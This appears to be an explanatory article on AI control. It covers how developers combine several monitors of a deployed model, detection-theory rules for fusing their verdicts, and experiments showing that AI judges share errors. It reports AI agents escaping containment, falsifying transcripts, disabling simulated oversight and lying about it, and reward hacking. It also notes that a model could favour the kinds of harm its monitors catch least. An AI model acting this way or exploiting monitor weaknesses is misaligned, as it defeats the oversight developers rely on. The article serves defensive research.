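# Combining several monitors into one safety system for a deployed AI model

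## Why a deployed AI model is watched by several monitors

AI control is research on deploying AI models so that they cannot do serious harm even if they are misaligned. A misaligned model has aims or dispositions that conflict with what its developer intended. Control researchers surround the model with checks instead of trying to change those aims. Monitors are among the most common checks. A monitor is a filter, a classifier, another AI model or a person that examines the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and gives a verdict or a score. Every monitor misses something, so developers run several and combine their results.

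A deployed model is one that people use for real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines deployment as putting a system "into operational use". That covers a chatbot open to the public, and developers also use the word for models that only their own staff can use. Many deployed models now work as agents, running code, browsing the web or sending messages over many steps with little human involvement. How much damage a model could do depends on which systems it can access. An agent that can use cloud computing, unlike a customer-service chatbot, could start new machines or copy a model's files elsewhere.

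Misalignment usually has ordinary causes. Training rewards a model for a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and the model can score well on it without doing what the developer intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, but their answers were no more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A more capable model could pursue a mistaken goal much further and hide it. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

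Training is still the first line of defence, and developers put most of their effort into making the model itself behave well. But they cannot yet guarantee that it will, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Bengio and colleagues call checks from outside the model a "second line of defence". In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use an older name, defence in depth, for the general strategy of stacking safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through.

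In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's claim, from its own report, that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time. The physicist Barak Shoshany had cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring do not work. Henry answers that monitoring cannot be called a failure when it was not switched on, which seems right. OpenAI's claim is still weaker evidence than a real detection would be, because the company was judging its own system in hindsight.

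### What each kind of monitor reads

Suppose a company has a coding agent repair a fault in its payments software, and the agent also copies customer records to an outside server. A monitor on outputs can catch the command that sends the data, but it may well miss the theft if the agent sends the records in small batches that look like ordinary traffic. A monitor on the agent's written reasoning can catch the plan before the agent acts, if the agent wrote the plan down. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output), might detect a pattern associated with deception even where the text looks innocent. A person who reviews the whole case may notice that the repair never required customer records, which no single step shows.

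Bengio and colleagues rate content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Developers also monitor how users behave and close the accounts of malicious ones. Some misuse is hard to spot this way, such as when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. Enforcement can also affect people who are doing useful safety research. With agents, the outputs that matter most are actions, which are strong evidence of what the agent did but poor evidence of why. For example, a deleted file doesn't show whether the agent wanted to clear space or hide something it had done.

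Many current models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and this text often shows why they acted. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that monitors with access to this text outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. However, the model under suspicion writes this evidence itself. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead. According to Henry, the evaluation group METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

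Some of a model's reasoning can also be missing from the text. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which makes it much harder for people to follow. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of the new design to keep the reasoning legible.

Probes work whether or not the model writes anything down, and they can be an efficient way to detect deception. Bengio and colleagues add that current methods lack robustness and reliability. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports a clear internal signal that probes can detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task. However, Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools,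 and reward hacking is only one kind of misbehaviour. Henry, who wants more monitoring of this sort, concedes that the tools are at an early stage. He quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in late 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments. The Hugging Face incident was such a case, and as far as the published reports show, nobody looked at the model's activations.

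Human reviewers have the widest view of any monitor but can check the least material. Bengio and colleagues call human review essential in some safety-critical uses, but people decide slowly and tend to trust automated systems more than they should (automation bias). They can also have too much to read. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that after the break-in, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), plus a message board that the agents had left behind in about 1.2 million fragments. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help them. In their report, they questioned how they could know that this AI was giving them a true account of the other AI.

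Much of what looks like human oversight already relies on AI judges, which are language models that assess another model's work. They are also common earlier in the process. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. An AI judge can read more text than any person and weigh context in a way that a simple filter cannot, but it costs much more to run than a probe.

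Monitors differ in which kinds of harmful case they usually flag and which kinds of harmless case they flag by mistake. If two monitors are weak on different kinds of harmful case, each catches some of what the other misses. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends multiple layers "that hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes", on the premise that every oversight method lets some misbehaviour through. How much the extra layers help depends heavily on whether their errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Monitors that read different things have some reason to fail on different cases, but their errors can still be correlated, especially when two of the monitors are similar language models.

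### From verdicts to a response

A control protocol is a plan that sets which monitors look at what, how their verdicts combine, and what happens next. In the payments example, a protocol might send every command through a filter and a probe, have an AI judge read the reasoning once per task, and hold any transfer of data to an outside address until a person approves it.

The middle part of the plan is the combination rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision. The simplest rules count how many monitors flag a case. Acting if any monitor flags it catches the most harm but also produces the most false alarms. Requiring all of them to flag it produces the fewest false alarms but misses the most harm. A finer rule weights each verdict by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the verdict is if the case is harmful than if it is harmless.

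Bengio and colleagues list five responses to an alarm: logging the event, filtering or changing the content, flagging unusual activity, shutting the system down and triggering a failsafe. A protocol can also consult a person. The harm done by a false alarm depends greatly on the response. An unnecessary log entry does almost no harm, while an unnecessary shutdown may lose a day's work, so it makes sense to require much stronger evidence for a shutdown than for a log entry.

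Timing also matters. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, distinguishes runtime filtering, which blocks an action before it takes effect, from catch-and-contain, which lets actions go ahead and shuts the system down when a bad one is discovered. Runtime filtering makes the agent wait for every verdict, so the monitors have to be fast. Catch-and-contain leaves time for slower, more careful monitors, but it suits only harm that someone can still undo or limit, unlike a leak of customer records, which can't be retrieved once they reach a stranger's server.

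OpenAI uses one monitoring protocol daily for models inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the protocol as numbered layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response.

### Catch rates, false alarms and the review budget

Two rates describe how well a monitor, or a whole protocol, tells harmful cases from harmless ones. The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most monitors give each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score at which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it reduces both, so improving one rate without worsening the other takes a better monitor or an additional one.

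A third number, the review budget, comes from outside the monitor. It is the number or share of cases that can get a costly examination, usually from people. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day, of which 20 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful) is 0.2%. A monitor scores each task from 0 to 100. Staff can review 200 tasks a day. They choose these at random from the flagged tasks and always recognise harm in the tasks they review.

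| Threshold | Harmful tasks flagged (of 20) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 9,980) | All flags | Harmful tasks that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 16 (catch rate 80%) | 499 (false-alarm rate 5%) | 515 | about 6 |
| 90 | 12 (catch rate 60%) | about 100 (false-alarm rate 1%) | about 112 | 12 |

The lower threshold has the better catch rate, but reviewers find half as much harm with it. At 70, they review fewer than two in five flags, so they never open most of the harmful tasks. If they started with the highest scores instead of drawing at random, they would find about 13 harmful tasks at the lower threshold, a small gain over the 12 found at the higher one, and would use the whole budget. A catch rate therefore means little without knowing how many false alarms come with it and who has time to sort them.

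Real AI judges have the same problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* covers a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three flags in five were wrong. Reviewers might tolerate that ratio, but it gets worse as misbehaviour gets rarer. In the invented example, with harm in one task out of 500 and a threshold of 70, there are about 31 false alarms for each real catch.

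### Usefulness and safety

A set of monitors should be judged on both how useful the model remains in ordinary operation and how safe the system is if the model is misaligned. Good performance on one is little evidence of good performance on the other. For example, a protocol that blocks every action is perfectly safe but worthless, while one that blocks nothing preserves all of the model's usefulness but provides no protection.

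Usefulness depends almost entirely on harmless cases, because nearly all cases are harmless. It falls as the monitors delay or block more good work, use more computing power and take up more of people's time. Some safeguards reduce usefulness even when no alarm sounds. Sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment, makes the agent easier to oversee, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it also stops the agent from doing tasks that require acting in the world. A developer can measure most of these effects directly on a normal week's traffic.

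A normal week's traffic is almost useless for measuring safety because it may contain no serious attempts at harm, or none that anyone recognised. A misaligned model also might not produce harmful cases at random. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of cases for three equally common kinds of harm and 35% for a fourth, equally common kind, which averages to 80%. If the model has some information about this weakness and favours the fourth kind, the catch rate that matters is 35%. This is the worst-case catch rate, measured on the kind of harmful case that the combined system handles least well. Researchers have to construct harmful cases on purpose to estimate it, which is harder because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

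The evidence here on both questions comes from detection theory, experiments on AI judges, monitoring systems in use, and redundancy in other fields. It does not include tests of particular control protocols.

### The case for outside checks and the main doubts

Control is attractive mainly because it does not require proof that the model is aligned, which nobody has. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's three approaches (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour) and explains where each falls short. If monitors outside the model reliably stop customer records from leaking, they prevent that harm whether the agent had a mistaken goal, misread an instruction or was carrying out a plan. The same monitors are therefore useful with a well-meaning model too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes plain mistakes,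 unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that effective monitoring can detect.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI companies now oversee the agents they run internally mainly with AI monitors, often built from their own in-house models. The paper proposes six claims that outside evaluators should check. The first three are that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, that they would detect an agent operating there without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The first claim was false at OpenAI in July, which made the other two irrelevant.

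The second and third claims face the most serious doubt about the whole approach, which is that monitors may fail against a model more capable than they are. In 2024, *Safety Cases* rated monitoring as strong in practicality and in the most assurance it could give, but only weak to moderate in scalability, because it forecast that systems far beyond human ability would probably be difficult to monitor. Taylor and colleagues have since used pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. By December 2026, they had found many of those properties weakening, some faster than they had expected.

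Using stronger AI judges as monitors helps with the gap in ability but makes trust harder to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, warns that people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system once AI does the overseeing. Monitors can still be justified today, but because of this doubt, a catch rate measured on one model is weak evidence about the catch rate on its successor.

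The other doubt concerns harm that nobody is looking for. People choose what a filter blocks, which examples a probe learns from, and what instructions an AI judge follows. If none of them thought of a certain kind of misbehaviour, it may pass every monitor, however different the monitors are. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, and proposes using reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of them. This can find failures that nobody anticipated, but it depends on users being there to react, so it doesn't help when an agent works alone for hours.

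In 2026, OpenAI staff saw a model trained for very long tasks fail in new ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of the agent's whole course of action before restoring access to a limited group. This is a sensible way to learn, as long as the first failure of each new kind does not cause unacceptable harm.

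## How detection theory combines several verdicts

Detection theory is the branch of statistics for deciding from imperfect evidence whether something is there. Engineers developed much of it for radar and later for networks of cheap sensors that report to one centre. Barbarossa, Sardellitti and Di Lorenzo (2013), in *Distributed detection and estimation in wireless sensor networks*, describe the task as building a reliable system from many nodes that may each be unreliable. A developer with several imperfect monitors has the same task, and the mathematics applies almost unchanged.

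In an invented example, monitor A catches 80% of harmful cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones, while monitor B catches 60% and raises a false alarm on 1%. We assume for now that their errors are independent. That means B is equally likely to miss a harmful case whether or not A missed it, and equally likely to raise a false alarm on a harmless case whether or not A raised one. The two monitors will still agree fairly often, because both respond to harm.

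If the monitors' verdicts are independent, multiplying the rates gives the frequency of each possible pair of verdicts. For example, B is the only monitor to flag 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of harmful cases.

| Verdicts | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 48% | 0.05% | 960 |
| Only B flags | 12% | 0.95% | 12.6 |
| Only A flags | 32% | 4.95% | 6.5 |
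| Neither flags | 8% | 94.05% | 0.085 |

The combination rule determines which of these pairs count as an alarm. If the system acts when either monitor fires, it catches 92% of the harm with a false-alarm rate of 5.95%. If it acts only when both fire, it catches 48% and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.05%.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose the developer can accept a false-alarm rate of 2%. The either-fires rule produces three times that rate, and the both-fire rule uses almost none of the allowance. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules that keep within a given false-alarm rate, none catches more harm than the rule that flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios.

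In symbols, let v be a pattern of verdicts, h(v) the probability of that pattern if the case is harmful, and n(v) its probability if the case is harmless. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(v) = h(v) / n(v)

For a false-alarm limit α, the best rule has a threshold t and a probability γ:

- if Λ(v) > t, flag the case
- if Λ(v) = t, flag it with probability γ
- if Λ(v) < t, let it pass

The designer sets t and γ so that the false-alarm rate comes to exactly α.

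It helps to think of α as money. Flagging a pattern costs some false alarms and buys some catches, and the likelihood ratio is the number of catches per unit of cost, so the designer should buy the best bargains first. The proof is short. Let r(v) be the probability that this rule flags pattern v, and s(v) the same probability for any other rule that stays within α. Consider the product

[r(v) − s(v)] × [h(v) − t·n(v)]

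Where Λ(v) is above t, the second bracket is positive and r(v) is 1, so the first bracket can't be negative. Where Λ(v) is below t, the second bracket is negative and r(v) is 0, so the first bracket can't be positive. The product is therefore never negative. Summing it over all patterns shows that using r instead of s raises the catch rate by at least t times the difference in their false-alarm rates. That difference can't be negative, because r uses the whole allowance and s doesn't exceed it.

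In the example, cases that both monitors flag add 0.05% to the false alarm rate, and cases that only B flags add 0.95%. The rule flags all of these, which is every case that B flags, for a false alarm rate of exactly 1%. The limit allows another 1%. Flagging every case that only A flags would add 4.95%, so the rule flags a random 20% of them. Its catch rate is 60% plus a fifth of 32%, or about 66%. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) gives the same method for any number of sensors n, which is to sort the 2ⁿ patterns by likelihood ratio, then find the threshold and the random fraction that meet the limit.

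The gain from combining is smaller here than one might expect. A developer who consulted only A on a random quarter of cases and only B on the rest would also have a false-alarm rate of 2%, and would catch 65%. If the developer allows a false-alarm rate of only 1%, the best rule is to follow B and ignore A. At 5%, the best rule catches 86%, against 80% for A alone. How much a second monitor helps depends heavily on how many false alarms the developer can tolerate.

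The same ordering helps when reviewers can't open every flag: they should start with the double flags, then take B's, and only then A's.

Taking a random fifth of A's flags is necessary only because two yes-or-no verdicts sort cases into so few groups. Finer evidence mostly removes the need to randomise, and statisticians seldom do it in practice.

### The Chair–Varshney rule

Two monitors can produce four patterns of verdicts, but ten can produce 1,024, which makes a table listing every pattern impractical to fill in. If the monitors' errors are independent, the table is unnecessary. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the best way to combine the decisions of a given set of detectors.

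Let cᵢ be the catch rate of monitor i and fᵢ its false-alarm rate. Under independence, the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the probabilities of the single verdicts. The likelihood ratio is then a product too, with one factor per monitor: cᵢ/fᵢ if the monitor flagged the case and (1 − cᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ) if it stayed silent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

- each flag adds log(cᵢ / fᵢ)
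- each silence adds log((1 − cᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ))

The system raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With natural logarithms, a flag from A adds log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and silence from A adds log(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. For B, the two numbers are 4.09 and −0.91. B's flag raises the total more than A's because B raises fewer false alarms, and A's silence lowers it more than B's because A misses less. The totals are 6.87 when both flag, 2.54 for B alone, 1.87 for A alone and −2.46 for neither, which matches the order in the table.

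This is a weighted vote. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) write the rule for AI judges with one weight per judge plus a constant. A judge's weight is what its flag adds minus what its silence adds, so A's is 4.33 and B's is 5.00. A monitor that flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate has a weight of zero. If it flags harmless cases at a higher rate than harmful ones, its weight is negative and its flags count as evidence that a case is harmless.

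A monitor that did not run should leave the likelihood ratio unchanged, whereas one that ran and raised no flag should lower it. If A flags a case while B is down, the ratio is 16, but software that records B as silent would calculate 6.5. A system that simply counts flags has a similar problem, and Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that the threshold has to change when some reports are missing.

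Designers can choose the threshold in two ways. Chair and Varshney minimized total errors, which requires knowing the base rate. When one task in 500 is harmful, a pattern of verdicts needs a likelihood ratio above 499 before harm is more likely than not. Only a flag from both monitors meets that threshold, and about a third of these double flags are still false alarms. If a missed harm is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 5 and a flag from either monitor is enough. In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) assumed that nobody knows the base rate and had the designer set the false-alarm rate instead, as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That fits AI control better, because a developer can count false alarms but has very little idea how often a deployed model will attempt serious harm.

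### Either, both and majority rules

Many systems count flags without weighting them. In medicine, acting if either of two tests is positive is called "believe the positive", and acting only if both are is called "believe the negative", according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. Doctors can also use the first result to decide which patients get the second test, which reduces the number of tests. Abdelkader and colleagues treat the either, both and majority rules as versions of one rule, which raises an alarm if at least k of the n sensors do. In that rule, k is 1 if any sensor is enough, n if all must agree, and just over half of n for a majority.

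Counting flags is the best method when the monitors' errors are independent and all the monitors have the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, because every flag then carries the same weight. In an example from Thomopoulos and colleagues, four sensors each have a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Raising an alarm when at least two of them fire increases the catch rate to 99.95% and reduces the false-alarm rate to 1.4%.

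They also proved that two monitors with the same rates and independent errors are no better than one if the pair has to keep the false-alarm rate of a single monitor. With two copies of A and 5% false alarms allowed, the best rule accepts every double flag, which covers 64% of the harm, and a random half of the single flags, which adds half of 32%. The total is 80%, the same as one copy catches. The two copies often disagree, and there is nothing to break the tie. A third copy raises the catch rate to about 93%. In a pair, a second monitor with different rates is more useful than a duplicate. Adding B, which catches less than A, raised the total to 86% at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

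When monitors differ a lot in quality, majority voting can be worse than ignoring most of them. B alone catches 60% of harm with a 1% false-alarm rate. If B is combined with two weak monitors that each catch 30% with a 20% false-alarm rate, the majority vote catches 34% with a 4.3% false-alarm rate, because the two weak monitors can outvote B. The Chair–Varshney rule avoids this because a weak monitor's flag adds only 0.41 to the score and its silence subtracts 0.13, so the pair can never cancel a flag from B.

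*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same holds for AI models that answer questions. If the models' errors are independent, majority voting is optimal when the models are equally accurate. When they are not, the best weight for each model on a question with two possible answers is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. The paper also shows that a weighted panel beats its best member whenever that member's weight is smaller than the sum of the other weights. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and two that are right 70% of the time have weights of 0.85 each. This panel does best by following the strong model, which gives 95% accuracy, compared with 89% for a majority vote.

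### From verdicts to scores

A yes-or-no verdict omits how far a monitor's score was above or below the threshold, but the lemma can also be applied to the scores themselves. Let v be the list of scores, and let h(v) and n(v) measure how common those scores are among harmful and harmless cases. The likelihood ratio is h(v)/n(v). If the monitors' errors are independent, its logarithm is the sum of the log likelihood ratios for the individual scores.

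Even a little of this information can help a lot. Suppose A's flags are either strong, appearing on 50% of harmful cases and 0.5% of harmless ones, or weak, appearing on 30% and 4.5%. The overall rates are still 80% and 5%. But a strong flag from A with no flag from B has a likelihood ratio of 40, higher than that of a flag from B alone, while a weak flag from A with no flag from B has a ratio of only 2.7. The best rule within the 2% limit takes all of B's flags, all of A's strong flags and a few of A's weak ones. It catches about 81% of harmful cases, up from 66%, and hardly needs the random draw.

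Thomopoulos and colleagues found the same in their system of four sensors. They let each sensor send one extra bit showing whether its reading was well clear of the threshold. The false-alarm rate fell from 1.4% to 0.13%, and the catch rate rose slightly, to 99.98%. Sending the full readings reduced false alarms only slightly more, to 0.1%. These figures assume normally distributed noise of a known size. An AI judge's scores may be distributed very differently, so one extra bit may not recover as much of the benefit of sending the full score.

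Averaging the scores is simple, but it is correct only if a point on one monitor's scale is as much evidence as a point on another's. *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) derives the best rule for a set of sensors and finds that less noisy sensors get more weight. A plain average can catch less harm than the better monitor alone. Suppose two monitors have independent, normally distributed scores with the same spread. Harmful cases score on average three standard deviations higher than harmless ones on the good monitor, and half a standard deviation higher on the poor one. With 1% false alarms, the good monitor alone catches 75% of the harm, while the plain average catches 56%. Weighting the good monitor six times as heavily, as the likelihood ratio requires, catches 76%.

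A poor monitor has little effect if it is weighted correctly, but if it gets the same weight as a good monitor, it can spoil the good monitor's results. Setting the right weights takes data. For example, if an AI judge gives a case a 90% chance of being harmful, that number can't be used as a likelihood ratio until someone checks how often the judge gives such a score to cases known to be harmful and to cases known to be harmless.

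### When monitors miss the same cases

All of these calculations multiplied the rates of different monitors, which assumes that the monitors are independent, and that is the easiest step to doubt. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers usually assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other. The paper's counterexample is a pair of Covid tests. The antibody test may take weeks to turn positive, and by then the infection has often cleared and the PCR test is negative again, so each test tends to be positive when the other is negative.

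Without independence, the individual rates only set limits. A misses 20% of harmful cases and B misses 40%. They can't both miss more than 20%, because A would have to miss every one of those cases. They might never miss the same case, because 20% and 40% fit side by side without overlapping. In general, if the miss rates are a and b, the share of harmful cases that both monitors miss lies between

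max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

In the example, both monitors miss between 0% and 20% of the harm, so the either-fires rule catches between 80% and 100%. The 92% from the earlier calculation falls within that range. The false-alarm rate is much less uncertain, between 5% and 6%.

The bottom of the range, 80%, is what A catches by itself. A developer who knows only the individual catch rates therefore can't promise that two monitors will catch more than the better one catches alone. With more monitors, the developer still can't promise more than the best one catches alone.

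Shared misses raise the catch rate of the both-fire rule, while they lower that of the either-fires rule. A veterinary study of tests for paratuberculosis in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives formulas with a single correction term, the covariance, which is positive when two tests tend to miss the same animals. For A and B, the share of harm that both miss is 8% plus the covariance, and the share that both catch is 48% plus the covariance. As the overlap in misses goes from none to complete, the catch rate of the either-fires rule falls from 100% to 80%, and that of the both-fire rule rises from 40% to 60%. The rule for a 2% allowance stays between 64% and 68% because it gets most of its catches from B alone.

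Two monitors can have correlated errors without influencing each other, simply because some kinds of harm are harder to spot. Suppose half of the harmful cases are data leaks and half are sabotage. Monitor A catches 95% of leaks and 65% of sabotage, which averages to 80%. Monitor B catches 85% of leaks and 35% of sabotage, which averages to 60%. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of harm, both monitors miss 23% of the sabotage and fewer than 1% of the leaks. Together they miss nearly 12% of all harmful cases, compared with 8% if their errors were independent overall. If B instead catches 35% of leaks and 85% of sabotage, its average is still 60%, but the joint misses fall to about 4%. Monitors with complementary strengths can therefore do better together than independent ones, but their overall catch rates aren't enough to tell whether they will.

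Dependence also changes which rule is best. In the worst case, B catches nothing that A misses, so a flag from B alone never appears on a harmful case and its likelihood ratio drops from 12.6 to zero. With a 2% false-alarm allowance, the best rule would ignore those flags, act on more of A's instead, and catch 68% of harmful cases. The rule that assumes independence ranks B's lone flags near the top and catches 64%.

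Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a more extreme example with three judges, two of them very similar. For one pattern of votes, a calculation that assumes independence gives a 97% probability to an answer whose true probability is 4%, even though it uses the correct error rate for every judge. The numbers are contrived, since the two similar judges are wrong more often than they are right. However, the paper also proves that even when every judge is better than chance, the independence rule can keep getting a fixed share of cases wrong as the panel grows, while the best rule's error rate shrinks to zero. This happens because the judges sometimes make the same mistake together, and the independence rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

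They then tested six language models as judges on three tasks. A method that modelled the dependence between judges was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, against 82% for weighted voting and 80% for a plain majority. For toxic comments the figures were 79%, 72% and 69%, and for summaries 68%, 61% and 60%. These gains are useful, but they came from ordinary judging tasks where both answers were common, and catching rare sabotage is a very different problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), weighting judges by accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points to a majority vote on one dataset.

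Fully modelling the dependence between monitors takes many numbers. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to correlated verdicts, but the extended rule needs the correlations among every pair of detectors, every group of three, and every larger group. A full model of ten monitors takes 1,023 numbers for harmful cases and as many again for harmless ones, while assuming independence takes only ten for each. Balasubramanian and colleagues compromise by modelling only the dependence between pairs, which still requires estimating up to 55 numbers for each class of case.

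### Error rates on the harm that will occur

The Chair–Varshney rule requires known catch and false-alarm rates, but *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these are not always available in practice. For AI monitors, the main difficulty is the catch rates, because developers have to estimate them on harmful cases they create themselves.

Developers often estimate the joint miss rate from a small number of test cases. Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful test cases and 8 of them get past both monitors. The 95% confidence interval for the true joint miss rate then runs from about 3.5% to 15%. More test cases would narrow the range, but only for harm that resembles the test cases.

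Some methods try to work without labelled cases. The adaptive scheme in the reinforcement-learning paper counts how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of all the others. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from the correlations between models' answers, since asking several models the same question costs far less than finding out the right answer. Both methods assume that the rest of the group is a fair guide to the truth. If the monitors all miss the same kind of harm, they will agree that a harmful case is harmless, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* contains a mild case of this failure. On one dataset where the judges' errors were highly correlated, a standard method for estimating error rates without labels scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the 72.0% for a plain majority vote.

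A further difficulty is that "harmful" covers many different cases, while the lemma compares two fully specified possibilities, each with definite probabilities. Radar engineers have the same problem. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Detector for QTMS Radar and Noise Radar* (2020) explains that "a target is present" covers a range of possible signals, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that the usual likelihood-ratio detector is the best one, and concludes that in this case it isn't. One solution is to give each case a weight. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025), in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*, derive the best rules for such problems, which use a suitably weighted likelihood ratio.

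For AI monitors, the weights would be a forecast of what kinds of harm the model will attempt, and the theory offers the least help with making that forecast. In the version of the leak and sabotage example where both monitors are weak on sabotage, the either-fires rule catches 88% of the harm when the two kinds are equally common. If nine in ten harmful cases are sabotage, the same monitors under the same rule catch a little under 80%. A model that picks its actions with the rule in mind could shift the mix even further toward sabotage.

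The developer may also fail to notice that the forecast is wrong. Suppose the developer adopts the rule for a 2% false-alarm allowance and expects it to catch 66% of harmful traffic. Then a new kind of harm appears, and B catches only 20% of it. If the errors are still independent, the rule catches about 33% of the new harm, half of what the developer expected. The false-alarm rate stays at 2% because the harmless traffic hasn't changed. Reviewers would see about as many flags as usual, and nearly all of them would still be false alarms.

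## Experiments on whether AI judges make the same mistakes

If either monitor A or monitor B can raise the alarm, together they catch between 80% and 100% of the harm, depending on how much their misses overlap. Only measuring the overlap can narrow that range for a real pair of monitors. Since 2025, researchers have measured it for many AI judges, mostly on questions with known answers. They have repeatedly found that the judges err together far more often than independent judges would, even when different companies built them. It is less clear how much this matters for catching a harmful action.

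### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the data from Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer.

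On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. Actual pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, chance agreement is about 13%, and actual pairs agreed 42% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

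Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference than company. The regression estimates that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss if their accuracy is average, and on about 74% if each is one standard deviation above average. Choosing the best available models for a panel therefore tends to select models that make the same mistakes.

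A test of newer models found even more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' answers also clustered by ability more than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

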